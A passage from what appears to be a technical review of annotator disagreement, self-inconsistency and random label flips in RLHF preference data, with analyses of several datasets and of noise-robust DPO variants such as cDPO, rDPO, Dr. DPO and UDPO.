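Scoring responses separately and comparing them directly produced disagreement on mostly different items. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the students' scores were at least three points apart, which happened for about 10% of separate scores and 13% of direct comparisons. The overlap between the two groups, measured like an F1 score, was 0.25, compared with about 0.11 expected by chance. The overlap may be low partly because a harsh and a lenient student can give the same response very different scores but still agree on which of two responses is better.

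PreferRead, a dataset from de Langis and colleagues, shows how annotators read text before making judgments that sometimes differ. Three crowdworkers judged each of its 1,000 items. They had to move the mouse over blurred words to reveal them, which recorded what they read and for how long.

Annotators who agreed were more likely to re-read, and most people who re-read returned last to the response they went on to choose. Annotators who disagreed were more likely to go back and forth between the two responses, and they read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. These differences are small. People may both read more slowly and disagree more when two responses are close in quality, in which case telling annotators to read faster would not help. The statistical tests treated pairs of annotators as independent although the same person appeared in several pairs, which makes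 the results look more certain than they are.

Annotators also skipped words towards the end of responses, especially in the ones they rejected. De Langis and colleagues found no link between how much annotators read and how often they agreed. However, two annotators can agree because they missed the same error, for example if both stopped reading before the last paragraph.

### Remove split pairs or learn from them?

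Wang and colleagues removed split pairs from the HelpSteer datasets because they thought that annotators could not establish a confident preference and that training on such pairs might add noise. But they recognize that people can disagree for good reasons. The HelpSteer2 paper attributes some of the differences to individual preferences, and the HelpSteer3 paper says large disagreements may arise because the task was too subjective or because annotators missed something important. Three of the researchers, Zhilin Wang, Yi Dong and Olivier Delalleau, also worked on *Diverging Preferences*.

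The best argument for removal is that the resulting reward models do well. On RewardBench, a benchmark of paired responses, a Llama 3 70B model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8%. The same base model scored 66.1% when trained on the original HelpSteer, which had one annotator per response, and 73.9% when trained on Anthropic's much larger dataset. But these datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and annotators, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering. Every RewardBench pair also has one response labeled as better, so the benchmark can't show whether a model serves people with minority tastes.

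Another approach keeps every vote but gives some annotators less influence. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates how reliable each MultiPref annotator is and which votes are likely to be right, repeatedly using each estimate to improve the other. More than one automatic judge rated models trained this way above models trained with ordinary DPO. However, the method will wrongly rate annotators as unreliable if they consistently prefer short answers in a group that prefers long ones. Automatic judges may not detect the loss of these annotators' preferences if they usually favor one side when annotators disagree, as Zhang's did.

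Another argument for keeping the disagreement is that the HelpSteer rule doesn't reliably remove split pairs. Suppose five annotators give the scores −3, −2, 1, 2 and 3. The three most similar are 1, 2 and 3, so the pair enters the dataset as a clear win for response 2, and the two scores favouring response 1 are dropped. With five annotators, the two-point rule can never remove a pair, because at least three must favour the same response and their scores can't differ by more than two points.

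Many splits may not reflect lasting differences between people. Dsouza and Kovatchev compared each student's direct choices with the preferences implied by that student's separate scores. Weighted kappa was 0.50, against 0.40 between different students. If kappa is treated as a share of the variation in votes, about 40% was common to both students, at least 10% was a lasting personal difference, and up to half came from passing influences or the format of the question. This is a rough calculation from one group of students who were given deliberately vague instructions, but it suggests that a model of user differences would also have to handle a lot of noise.

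MultiPref could provide a better test because it identifies its annotators, who labelled about 225 pairs each on average. Researchers could use some of an annotator's votes to estimate her preferences, such as how much she likes long answers, and then predict her votes on other pairs where annotators disagreed. If the predictions are no more accurate than the majority vote, removing or down-weighting dissenting votes would lose little. If they are much more accurate, the dissenting votes contain information about what particular users want, and developers should keep them with a record of who cast them.

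## Annotators who contradict their own earlier ratings

A record of who cast each vote is useful only if people would cast the same vote again. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that they often wouldn't, because some recorded votes don't express a real preference. They think developers should check for this before deciding how to combine votes or model differences between people. Their examples show that annotators do contradict themselves, but it is much less clear how often this happens or how it affects a trained model.

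### Four kinds of response

Survey researchers have known about this problem since 1964, when Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, gave almost unrelated answers. They seemed to have no opinion and to be answering out of politeness. Ghafouri and colleagues apply this idea to annotation and distinguish four kinds of response.

| Response | What lies behind it | Typical sign | Suggested treatment |
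|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference, only the need to enter something | Very different ratings of the same simple item | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment made on the spot from whatever stands out | Ratings that change with the wording | Ask a better question, interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | A misread task or an unread response | A high score for an obvious failure | Fix the task or screen annotators |
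| Genuine preference | A real view, perhaps not yet settled | Similar ratings on different occasions | Train on it |

Measurement artifacts are annotation errors, and genuine preferences that differ between people are label variation. Non-attitudes and constructed preferences fit neither category well, because the annotator made no mistake but might give a different label tomorrow.

Unlike a non-attitude, a constructed preference carries some information that a model can learn. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if an annotator chooses response A in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably train on this as a weak preference for A.

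Repeating items can miss differences in how annotators interpret a term. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each can still repeat her own ratings perfectly. To detect the difference, researchers have to ask annotators how they understood the word or compare how groups of annotators use it across many items.

### Contradictions in two datasets

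Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two existing datasets. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people talk to 21 language models and rate each response with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

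Ghafouri and colleagues used a model to find pairs of items that were similar in meaning and rated by the same person. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

They then narrowed the 136 PRISM pairs to 44 in which the prompt, response and model were all identical, and sorted these by hand. They classed 25 (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 (32%) as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

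In their main example of a non-attitude, a user wrote "Hello" and received the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?", which the same annotator scored 10, 50 and 100. A single view about greetings is unlikely to produce all three scores. In a case they classed as a constructed preference, an annotator gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. She may have seen the answer as balanced one time and evasive the other. Their examples of measurement artifacts include one annotator's scores of 47 and 1 for a response that only repeated the user's words.

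### What the percentages count

Most of the 136 PRISM pairs are not repeats. The prompts were identical in 135 of them, but the responses were identical in only 65. In the other 71 pairs, annotators gave different scores to different responses or, in one case, to responses to different prompts. The slider is meant to let annotators score different responses differently, so the 19.9% is not a rate of self-contradiction.

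In an appendix, the rate for PRISM at the same similarity threshold is much higher, at 55% of 43,933 pairs. Most pairs in this larger set are probably also different responses to the same prompt, since a single opening prompt with four responses yields six pairs.

The 57% figure has a different limitation, which Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. They selected the 44 cases because the scores were far apart, so the figure describes contradictions, not ratings in general. Estimating how often annotators contradict themselves would also require the number of exact repeats that received similar scores.

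Many of the 44 may not even come from separate occasions. After the opening prompt, PRISM showed two responses from the same model at each turn. If the user has just written "thank you", a model may easily produce the same reply twice. Several of the published examples look like this, with remarks that make sense only in the middle of a conversation. An annotator who gave two identical replies 100 and 50 may therefore have been looking at both at once. (The three scores for the greeting can't all come from one such turn, which has only two responses.)

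The score of 50 is also suspiciously common. It appears in four of the nine PRISM examples in the paper, including the greeting, although annotators could not see the numbers. If the slider started in the middle, some of these scores may come from annotators who never moved it. Such scores would be measurement artifacts that a better interface would prevent.

Side-by-side duplicates would also do no harm as preference pairs. A reward model gives identical texts the same score, so the gap in the Bradley-Terry formula is always zero and training on the pair changes nothing. The gap is also zero in DPO. An erratic score does harm when the developer compares the greeting with a different response, because the greeting loses if its score is 10 and wins if its score is 100.

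The class assigned to a contradiction also depends heavily on the subject of the conversation. All 18 contradictions about generic exchanges such as greetings became non-attitudes, as did 7 of the 8 about factual questions. None of the other 18 did. The coding rules make this pattern likely, because Ghafouri and colleagues called a case a non-attitude when they couldn't think of a plausible preference about that kind of content. They would code an accidental slider movement as a non-attitude if the topic was a greeting and as a constructed preference if it was politics. They nonetheless take the pattern as evidence that the classes capture something real.

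### Similar prompts with different meanings

The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of the pairs to be equivalent. In the other four, which account for 392 of the 673 comparisons, they expected one prompt to get a higher harm rating. In one of these pairs, one prompt asked for a description of children tormenting a cat and the other asked for a more graphic version.

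In 106 of those 392 comparisons, the annotator rated the prompt that the researchers considered worse as more harmful by over 15 points. The researchers call this consistent when they analyse the pairs, yet it counts towards the 35.7%. It makes up 44% of the 240 supposed inconsistencies. (The main text defines these categories differently from the appendix, but only the appendix's definitions fit the total of 240.)

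The three equivalent pairs give a fairer estimate. An annotator's two scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of comparisons and by more than 30 points in 16.7%. Differences of more than 30 points occurred in 5% of comparisons for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, 22% for two requests about finding weaknesses in software, and 24% for two about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

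Even these prompts may not mean quite the same thing. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each original prompt, from completely harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two. Two similar prompts in the final set were therefore probably written to differ in harm. The two reactor prompts had average ratings of 79.6 and 64.7, so annotators as a group saw a difference. One prompt mentions ignoring alarms, and the other could pass for a badly worded question about efficiency. Such differences could explain many smaller gaps between an annotator's ratings, but they don't explain why one annotator rated these two prompts 100 and 0.

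PluriHarms also differs from the usual RLHF data because its annotators judged users' requests without seeing any responses. An annotator may be unsure how dangerous a question about reactors is but still know which of two answers to it she prefers.

### Why averaging doesn't remove a lean

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that contradictory ratings err in one direction. If so, a developer can't remove the error by collecting more ratings and averaging them. Annotators with below-median inconsistency gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher than the rest, and an annotator's inconsistency correlated at −0.65 with their average harm rating.

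Suppose a share $q$ of annotators rate $b$ points away from the others, whose average is $\mu$. With $n$ ratings that each have a random error of standard deviation $\sigma$, the average is

$$\bar r = \mu + q\,b + \bar\varepsilon, \qquad \mathrm{SD}(\bar\varepsilon) = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

More ratings reduce the random error but leave $qb$ unchanged. If the consistent half of the annotators rate a prompt 55 on average and the other half rate it 13.2 points lower, the overall average approaches 48.4 as ratings accumulate. With a cut-off of 50, adding more annotators in the same proportions would still leave the prompt classed as harmless.

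Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five annotators and report that removing the inconsistent ones flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. Their appendix puts the number at 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3%. Another 11 flipped when only inconsistent annotators voted. Together these make 18.7%, so the main figure may combine the two counts, or it may come from a smaller set of prompts. Flips should be more common here than in ordinary data because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts, where a small shift in the average is enough to change the label.

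The measure of inconsistency behind these results doesn't use repeated ratings or matched prompts. It compares how much an annotator's ratings vary within a theme, such as child harm or privacy, with how much they vary across all themes:

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of her ratings within a theme}}{\text{expected variance of as many of her ratings picked at random}}$$

An annotator who carefully separates mild from severe prompts on the same theme will look less consistent than one who rates them all 95.

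Strict annotators can also look more consistent because the scale stops at 100. Suppose one annotator rates five mild prompts on one theme 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, and five harmful prompts on another theme 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. A stricter annotator adds 30 points to each score, up to the limit, so her last three scores are all 100. On the harmful theme, the inconsistency is 0.27 for the lenient annotator and 0.12 for the strict one. Averaged over both themes, the figures are 0.27 and 0.24. The stricter annotator gets the better score even though neither annotator is erratic. This effect could account for part of the 13.2-point difference.

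A flipped majority also doesn't show which label was right. The stricter annotators may have been more careful, or just stricter. One could check whose ratings more closely follow the prompts' intended harm levels, though a language model set those levels. Ghafouri and colleagues did not retrain a reward model and say it is an open question whether filtering or weighting annotators would improve one.

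### Their replies to objections

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the four kinds of response need different treatment, in reply to some researchers who would handle them all with better statistical models of noise, for instance by giving each annotator her own error rate. A single noise term can't distinguish an uninformative rating from one that is informative as long as the wording stays fixed. This is a good argument if developers can tell these two kinds of rating apart, but the 44 cases don't show that they can.

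They answer the objection that RLHF already works well enough by saying that aggregation may not remove errors that depend on wording or topic. They concede that nobody knows how common such errors are or how much they matter for finished models. They also do not accept that human feedback will soon become unimportant. Developers increasingly train models on tasks with checkable answers but still use human judgments for safety training, personalization and evaluation.

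Another objection is that annotators were not paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that contradictions persist among people who pass attention checks, and that the contradictions vary with content and wording. But inattention could also vary with content, since a greeting gives an annotator little reason to concentrate. Boredom explains the scores of 10, 50 and 100 at least as simply as the absence of an attitude does. Under either explanation, the suggested remedy is to give such ratings less weight.

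The best answer to the objection that repeating items costs too much is one paper's example, in which five annotators rate 2,000 items each at $0.50 per rating. Repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. The paper recommends at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. That minimum will identify only very erratic annotators. If an annotator gives the same rating 80% of the time, 20 repeats give a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, while the 100 repeats per annotator in the example give about 8.

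Developers couldn't replace these repeat ratings with a screening questionnaire, because annotators' demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the variation in inconsistency. Inconsistency differed more between harm themes than between annotators.

### Self-agreement as a limit on agreement

Agreement between two people is hard to interpret without knowing how far each agrees with herself. Suppose every annotator has a settled preference on each pair of responses but sometimes records the other choice, independently each time and equally often for everyone. If she repeats her own choice with probability $R$, two annotators who want the same thing also agree with probability $R$, and two who want opposite things agree with probability $1-R$. If a share $s$ of annotator pairs want the same thing, overall agreement $A$ is

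$$A = sR + (1-s)(1-R), \qquad s = \frac{A+R-1}{2R-1}$$

In the study of liked and disliked passages, two annotators picked the same response about 73% of the time. Very different situations could produce that rate.

| How often an annotator repeats her own choice | Share of annotator pairs who want the same thing |
|---|---|
| 73% | 100% |
| 80% | 88% |
| 90% | 79% |
| 100% | 73% |

In the top row, everyone wants the same thing, and collecting more votes will reveal it. In the bottom row, all the disagreement comes from lasting differences, and a majority vote overrules people who have valid reasons for their choice. These cases can't be told apart in most preference datasets because no annotator rates the same pair twice.

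Self-agreement is also an imperfect measure of reliability. Annotators who remember their earlier answers will repeat them, and so will those who consistently misread an instruction. People may also change their answers because they have improved. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) tests for this by having people label the same texts before and after a long annotation task. Small samples can mislead too. In the study of suggested error marks, translators working without suggestions gave scores that correlated less with their own scores from two months earlier than with other people's. Under the simple model above, people can't agree less with themselves than with each other, so this result probably reflects sampling error or a change in how they scored.

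### Marking the same text twice

Few researchers have had people mark spans in the same text twice. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) compares three annotations of each of three Sumerian myths, all made by one expert at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Each time, the expert divided the myth into segments and gave each one of seven functions, such as "contact", "exchange" or "return". Kappa was between 0.47 and 0.73 for the boundaries, but only between 0.17 and 0.29 for the functions. The expert had designed the categories, so unfamiliarity with them can't explain the changes.

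In two of the myths, the expert often assigned much the same functions in the same order but started them one step earlier or later. Each label then looks wrong in a label-by-label comparison, although the overall reading has hardly changed.

The two people who annotated interpreters' speech, described earlier, also agreed better on boundaries than on labels. Two people who label a span differently may therefore not hold different views, since one person's labels can differ as much from her own earlier ones. However, the expert had to assign every line to a segment, which is easier to repeat than deciding which few passages in an answer deserve a mark.

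Shvets suggests detecting annotators who secretly use a language model by looking for a gap between stable boundaries and unstable labels, because the three models tested had no consistent gap. One person is too few to establish such a rule, and *Correction as Annotation* (2026) offers a counterexample. Its author corrected the grammatical analysis of medieval Latin documents. When phrases recurred weeks or months later, the author gave them the same part-of-speech labels 99.3% of the time and the same grammatical relations 99.65% of the time, without a record of earlier decisions. The author calls these figures an upper bound, because repeated phrases are the easiest to label consistently, but they still show that a person's labels can be very stable when the categories are clear.

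Changes in an annotator's early choices can also lower agreement on later ones. For *Sentence, Phrase, and Triple Annotations to Build a Knowledge Graph* (2020), one person selected sentences from research papers, then selected phrases within them and linked the phrases into statements. Agreement between the two versions was low for phrases and statements, largely because the annotator added sentences in the second version, and these contained new phrases. Likewise, a person who marks different faults the second time will give different reasons, even if her view of each fault is the same.

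*VariErr NLI* offers the closest evidence on whether annotators' written reasons are consistent over time. Its annotators later judged whether their own reasons still made sense, but recognizing a good reason is easier than producing it again. A direct test would have annotators mark a response and explain their marks, repeat the task a month later without seeing their first attempt, and then review both versions. If an annotator marked different passages but endorsed all of them, the versions would differ because she left out marks she agreed with. If she rejected her earlier marks, this would show that at least some of the disagreement between annotators comes from judgments they later change.

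## What randomly flipped preference labels do to training

An annotator who prefers response A but clicks on B creates a reversed preference pair. Mistaken span marks also produce reversed pairs when they lead a rewriter to spoil a good passage. The simplest model of these errors gives every label the same chance of being wrong, called the flip rate, $e$, regardless of the responses or the annotator. Real errors usually depend on the item or the annotator, but researchers can calculate the effect of purely random flips and check it by adding as many as they like to a dataset.

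### Why the order survives and the confidence doesn't

Suppose a share $P$ of annotators prefer A to B. Records in favour of A come from people who prefer A and record it correctly, and from people who prefer B and slip. The share of records that favour A is therefore

$$P' = (1-e)P + e(1-P) = e + (1-2e)P$$

Suppose the correct label favors one response with probability $P = 0.8$, and each label is flipped with probability $e = 0.2$. The recorded label then favors that response with probability $P' = 0.68$. In the Bradley-Terry model, the best-fitting gap between the two responses' scores is $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$, so the flips shrink it from 1.39 to 0.75.

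Subtracting one half from both sides shows why A still comes out ahead:

$$P' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(P - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

When the flip rate $e$ is below 50%, $1-2e$ is positive and the majority's choice stays the same, though the majority looks smaller. At 50%, the labels contain no information.

Random flips shrink large gaps the most. Even if everyone prefers A, its share of the records can't exceed $1-e$, so the fitted gap can't exceed $\ln\frac{1-e}{e}$, which is 1.39 when 20% of labels are flipped and 0.41 when 40% are. At 20% flips, a true gap of 4 shrinks to 1.32, about a third of its size, while a very small gap keeps about 60% of its size.

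This uneven shrinkage can reverse the order of two responses that nobody compared directly. Suppose A beats C by 4 points, B beats D by 2, and D beats C by 1.9. B is then 3.9 points above C, so A should rank just above B. With 20% flips, the three gaps shrink to 1.32, 0.99 and 0.95. That puts B 1.94 points above C and A only 1.32, so B ranks first. Collecting more comparisons of the same three pairs wouldn't help.

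With limited data, even a direct comparison can give the wrong result. If five annotators vote on a pair where $P$ is 0.8 and no labels are flipped, the majority favours the wrong response 6% of the time. With a flip rate of 20%, that rises to 19%, and it takes about 17 votes to bring it back to 6%.

Most datasets have one label per pair, so a model has to learn from similar pairs instead of repeated votes, but the problem is the same. Flips multiply the signal by $1-2e$ without making the votes any less random. The amount of data needed to detect a signal grows with the inverse square of its size, so flips multiply that amount by $1/(1-2e)^2$. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) derive the same factor in *Provably Robust DPO* for a corrected version of DPO described below.

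| Flip rate | Pairs needed for each clean pair |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 |
| 20% | 2.8 |
| 30% | 6.3 |
| 40% | 25 |
| 45% | 100 |

By this rule, 10,000 pairs with 40% flips are worth about 400 clean ones. With a budget of 3,000 labels and a flip rate of 20%, labeling 3,000 different pairs once each is worth 1,080 clean pairs. If three annotators vote on each of 1,000 pairs instead, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and the labels are worth only about 630 clean pairs. So if errors are purely random and new pairs cost nothing to generate, labeling new pairs is a better use of the budget than repeated votes. But a developer needs some repeated votes to measure how often annotators disagree.

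### From agreement to a flip rate

If annotators all prefer the same response in each pair, and disagree only because they slip independently and equally often, their rate of agreement reveals the flip rate. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$A = (1-e)^2 + e^2, \qquad e = \frac{1-\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites an agreement rate of 73% for general instruction tasks, and agreement was roughly the same in CH-Wang's study of liked and disliked passages. An agreement rate of 73% gives a flip rate of about 16%. The 63% agreement between researchers and crowdworkers on Anthropic's conversations gives a flip rate of about 25%.

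The 25% flip rate for crowdworkers assumes that they and the researchers make errors equally often. If the researchers never made a mistake, the crowdworkers' flip rate would be 37%.

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, write that 20–40% of the preference pairs used in training are noisy. They count any label that differs from a reference, such as an expert's preference, as an error. Most of the rates they collected are for reward models and AI judges. The rate for human annotators is 19–37%, which would mean a flip rate of only 11–25% if the experts made mistakes as often as the crowdworkers. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization*, nonetheless repeat 20–40% as the share of noisy pairs in training datasets.

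The conversion from agreement rate to flip rate fails when annotators have different preferences. Suppose every annotator correctly labels the response they prefer, and in every pair 84% prefer the same response. Two annotators then agree 73% of the time. They also agree 73% of the time if all annotators prefer the same response in 46% of pairs and are evenly divided on the rest. In both cases the formula gives a flip rate of 16%, although the true rate is zero.

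More votes on the same pair don't solve this. A split of 68 to 32 could mean that 68% of people prefer A and no labels are flipped, that 80% prefer A and the flip rate is 20%, or that everyone prefers A and the flip rate is 32%. Repeat judgments by the same annotators, discussed in the previous section, would help separate random flips from settled minority preferences.

Cao and colleagues argue that for an algorithm meant to learn one shared preference, real differences of opinion are equivalent to noise. That is fair if only the ranking of the responses matters, because dissenting votes and labelling mistakes both shrink the gap between their scores. But only real disagreement is a good reason for a smaller gap. If the 84–16 split reflects real disagreement, a developer who corrected it for a flip rate of 16% would train the model as if everyone preferred the same response.

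### Two experiments that seem to conflict

Gao and colleagues found that raising the noise rate by 10 percentage points can lower a model's win rate by 30 percentage points. Shen and colleagues describe preference datasets as extremely robust to flipped labels, but the two findings are easier to reconcile than they seem.

In Gao's experiment, T5-Large, a language model with 770 million parameters, generated eight responses to each prompt. The prompts asked for summaries of Reddit posts or for replies in Anthropic's conversations. The researchers paired the responses, used a larger reward model to label the better one in each pair, and treated its labels as correct. They then flipped a share of these labels, trained T5-Large on them with DPO, and used the same reward model to compare its responses from before and after training. They repeated each experiment 5 to 10 times with different random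 seeds.

Below 30% noise, another 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. The well-known drop of 20 to 30 points occurred only above 40%, as labels went from very poor to useless, since labels with 50% flips are pure chance. At 45% noise, the trained model still beat its earlier version more than half the time, but at 50% it did worse than if it had not been trained. Cao and colleagues quote the 30-point drop without mentioning this range, which makes ordinary annotation errors look far more harmful than they were in this experiment.

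Gao and colleagues also tried some standard remedies. Keeping the model closer to its starting version (a higher $\beta$) didn't help in general, and neither did more dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Removing pairs in which the two responses were close in quality didn't help against random flips either, because such flips are just as common among clear-cut pairs, so the smaller dataset had the same flip rate.

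Shen and colleagues trained reward models on four public datasets after flipping some of the preference labels. They used four base models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters and measured each reward model's accuracy as how often it scored the preferred response higher on held-out pairs. With 30% of the labels flipped, 14 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept at least 88% of their best accuracy. The other two used Llama-2-7B, which kept 85% on one dataset and 79% on another.

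These percentages understate the loss because a reward model that guesses at random is right half the time. If a model's best accuracy is 70%, keeping 90% of that leaves it at 63%. Its advantage over guessing falls from 20 percentage points to 13, a loss of about a third. Keeping 79% would leave it at 55%, a loss of about three-quarters of the advantage.

The reward models also became much less confident, as the formula predicts. As the flip rate rose, the probabilities they gave to the preferred responses clustered around 0.5. On UltraFeedback, one of the four datasets, flipping 30% of labels lowered the calibration error (the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy) from 0.183 to 0.086. This drop suggests that the model trained on the original labels was overconfident, but it doesn't show that flipping labels made the model more useful. A model that gave every response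 a probability of 0.5 would have a calibration error of zero by this measure and would be useless.

The studies differ most in the range of flip rates they cover. The 16 accuracy figures are for a 30% flip rate, while Gao's steep losses began above 40%. Both studies found moderate damage at the flip rates they share.

They also measured different things. Accuracy depends only on which response has the higher score, whereas DPO also uses the size of the gap. At DPO's optimum, the odds of writing A instead of B are $\exp(\text{gap}/\beta)$ times those of the starting model. With Gao's $\beta$ of 0.5, a gap of 1.39 multiplies the odds by 16, but a gap of 0.75 multiplies them by only 4.5. The smaller gap still ranks A above B but changes the model's behaviour much less.

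A third difference is that Gao's labels had no errors before the flips, because the reward model that produced them also defined which labels were correct, whereas Shen's datasets already contained errors. If 16% of the labels were already wrong, flipping a random 30% of all labels would bring the total to about 36%.

A newer study allows a partial test of whether flips harm reward models less than DPO. In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained both on the same two datasets (Anthropic's helpfulness conversations and summaries of Reddit posts) and had GPT-5 compare the resulting responses with the model's responses from before preference training. They tested each reward model by having it choose the best of 20 responses, which depends only on the order of the scores. For Llama-3.2-3B, flipping 40% of labels lowered the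 reward models' win rates by 10 points on both datasets and DPO's by 16. But for Qwen-3-1.7B, the reward models lost 20 and 18 points, and DPO lost 17 and 19. So reward models aren't always more robust to flipped labels than DPO, at least when they have to find the best of many responses.

### Correcting for flips

If $d$ is the recorded winner's score minus the recorded loser's score, the ordinary DPO loss is $\ell(d) = -\ln\sigma(d)$.

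Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, uses label smoothing. It treats every record as right with probability $1-e$ and wrong with probability $e$:

$$L_{\text{cDPO}}(d) = (1-e)\,\ell(d) + e\,\ell(-d)$$

For a single record, this loss is lowest at a gap of $\ln\frac{1-e}{e}$, so the model stops becoming more confident at that point. This is useful if the model would otherwise memorize its training pairs, including the flipped ones. But smoothing shrinks the gap again, as if the labels had flipped a second time, rather than undoing the flips. In the example at the start of this section, 68% of the records favoured A. With $e$ set to 0.2, cDPO trains the model towards $0.8 \times 0.68 + 0.2 \times 0.32$, or about 0.61. The gap falls to 0.44, when it should be 1.39.

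Robust DPO (rDPO), from Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, subtracts the second term instead of adding it, and rescales the result:

$$L_{\text{rDPO}}(d) = \frac{(1-e)\,\ell(d) - e\,\ell(-d)}{1-2e}$$

On average, this equals the ordinary loss on clean labels. To see why, let $d$ be the gap in the direction that the annotator meant to record. With probability $1-e$ the record is correct and the loss is $L_{\text{rDPO}}(d)$. With probability $e$ it is flipped and the loss is $L_{\text{rDPO}}(-d)$. The average is

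$$\frac{(1-e)\big[(1-e)\ell(d) - e\,\ell(-d)\big] + e\big[(1-e)\ell(-d) - e\,\ell(d)\big]}{1-2e} = \frac{(1-e)^2 - e^2}{1-2e}\,\ell(d) = \ell(d)$$

The two terms in $\ell(-d)$ cancel, and $(1-e)^2 - e^2$ equals $1-2e$. The proof doesn't require annotators to agree. If 80% of them prefer A, rDPO with the right flip rate still trains the model toward an 80% preference for A.

The disadvantage is variance. The loss for a pair takes one of two values, depending on whether the label flipped, and these differ by $|d|/(1-2e)$. The variance is therefore

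$$\frac{e(1-e)}{(1-2e)^2}\,d^2$$

For a gap of 1, the variance is 0.44 at 20% flips, 6 at 40% and 25 at 45%. Near 50%, correct and flipped labels are almost equally common and nearly cancel out. Dividing by $1-2e$ magnifies the small difference that remains, along with the chance variation. Without that division, the variance stays bounded, but the useful signal shrinks towards zero.

Dr. DPO needs no estimate of the flip rate. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, weight each pair by how well the model already fits its label:

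$$L_{\text{Dr. DPO}} = -\beta' \ln\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma(d_i)^{1/\beta'}\right), \qquad w_i = \frac{\sigma(d_i)^{1/\beta'}}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_j \sigma(d_j)^{1/\beta'}}$$

Suppose the model gives the recorded winners of two pairs probabilities of 0.90 and 0.37, so the second label looks more likely to be wrong. With $\beta'$ at its default of 1, the pairs have weights of about 1.4 and 0.6. With $\beta'$ at 0.1, the weights are about 2 and 0, so the second pair has practically no effect. The "Dr." stands for "distributionally robustifying", after a family of methods that usually prepare a model for the worst plausible data. This formula does nearly the opposite, because it gives more weight to pairs that the model already gets right.

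The newest correction, UDPO, comes from Wang and colleagues. With $a = e/(1-e)$, its loss is

$$L_{\text{UDPO}}(d) = -\ln\frac{\exp(d)+a}{\exp(d)+1} = -\ln\big[e + (1-2e)\,\sigma(d)\big] + \ln(1-e)$$

The expression in square brackets is the observed probability $P'$ from the start of this section, so UDPO is, apart from a constant, the ordinary likelihood of data with random flips. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had considered this loss in 2024 and rejected it as biased, because its average over flips doesn't equal the clean loss. It is biased in that sense, but with enough data and the right flip rate, the gap that fits best is still the clean one. In the example, the loss fits 68% when $\sigma(d)$ is 0.8.

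The losses differ most in how strongly a single record pushes the score gap toward its recorded winner. The table uses a flip rate of 20% and two records. The model scores the recorded winner 2 points higher in the first record and 2 points lower in the second, so the second label is more likely to have been flipped.

| Loss | Winner already 2 points ahead | Winner 2 points behind |
|---|---|---|
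| DPO | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| cDPO | −0.08 | 0.68 |
| rDPO | 0.45 | 1.21 |
| Dr. DPO ($\beta'=1$, these two records only) | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| UDPO | 0.09 | 0.23 |

Ordinary DPO pushes about seven times harder on the suspicious record than on one that agrees with the model. rDPO pushes even harder on it, but its average push is correct. Suppose the model's ranking is correct and everyone shares it. Four records in five then push the right way with a strength of 0.45, and the fifth pushes the wrong way with a strength of 1.21. The average is $0.8 \times 0.45 - 0.2 \times 1.21$, or 0.12, which is the push ordinary DPO would give on a clean record. With flipped labels, ordinary DPO averages −0.08, so training narrows the gap again.

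rDPO's averaging only works if the model sees many similar pairs. On a record that it already fits, the push never falls below $e/(1-2e)$, which is 0.33 at 20% flips and 2 at 40%. A large model that can memorize individual pairs could therefore keep lowering its loss by becoming ever more certain of each one, flipped or not.

Dr. DPO and UDPO avoid this by relying on the model's own ranking, which is a good idea once that ranking is mostly right. But a flipped label looks the same as a correct label the model hasn't learned yet, or as an annotator's unusual but valid preference.

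Wang and colleagues point out that developers rarely know the true flip rate, and say an advantage of UDPO is that setting the rate too high does no harm. But their proof assumes that everyone prefers the same response. With 80% of annotators preferring A, a true flip rate of 20% and an assumed rate of 40%, UDPO has no finite best-fitting gap. More training keeps pushing the model towards certainty that A is better, so it stops reflecting the preference of the 20% who favour B.

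### How the corrections compare

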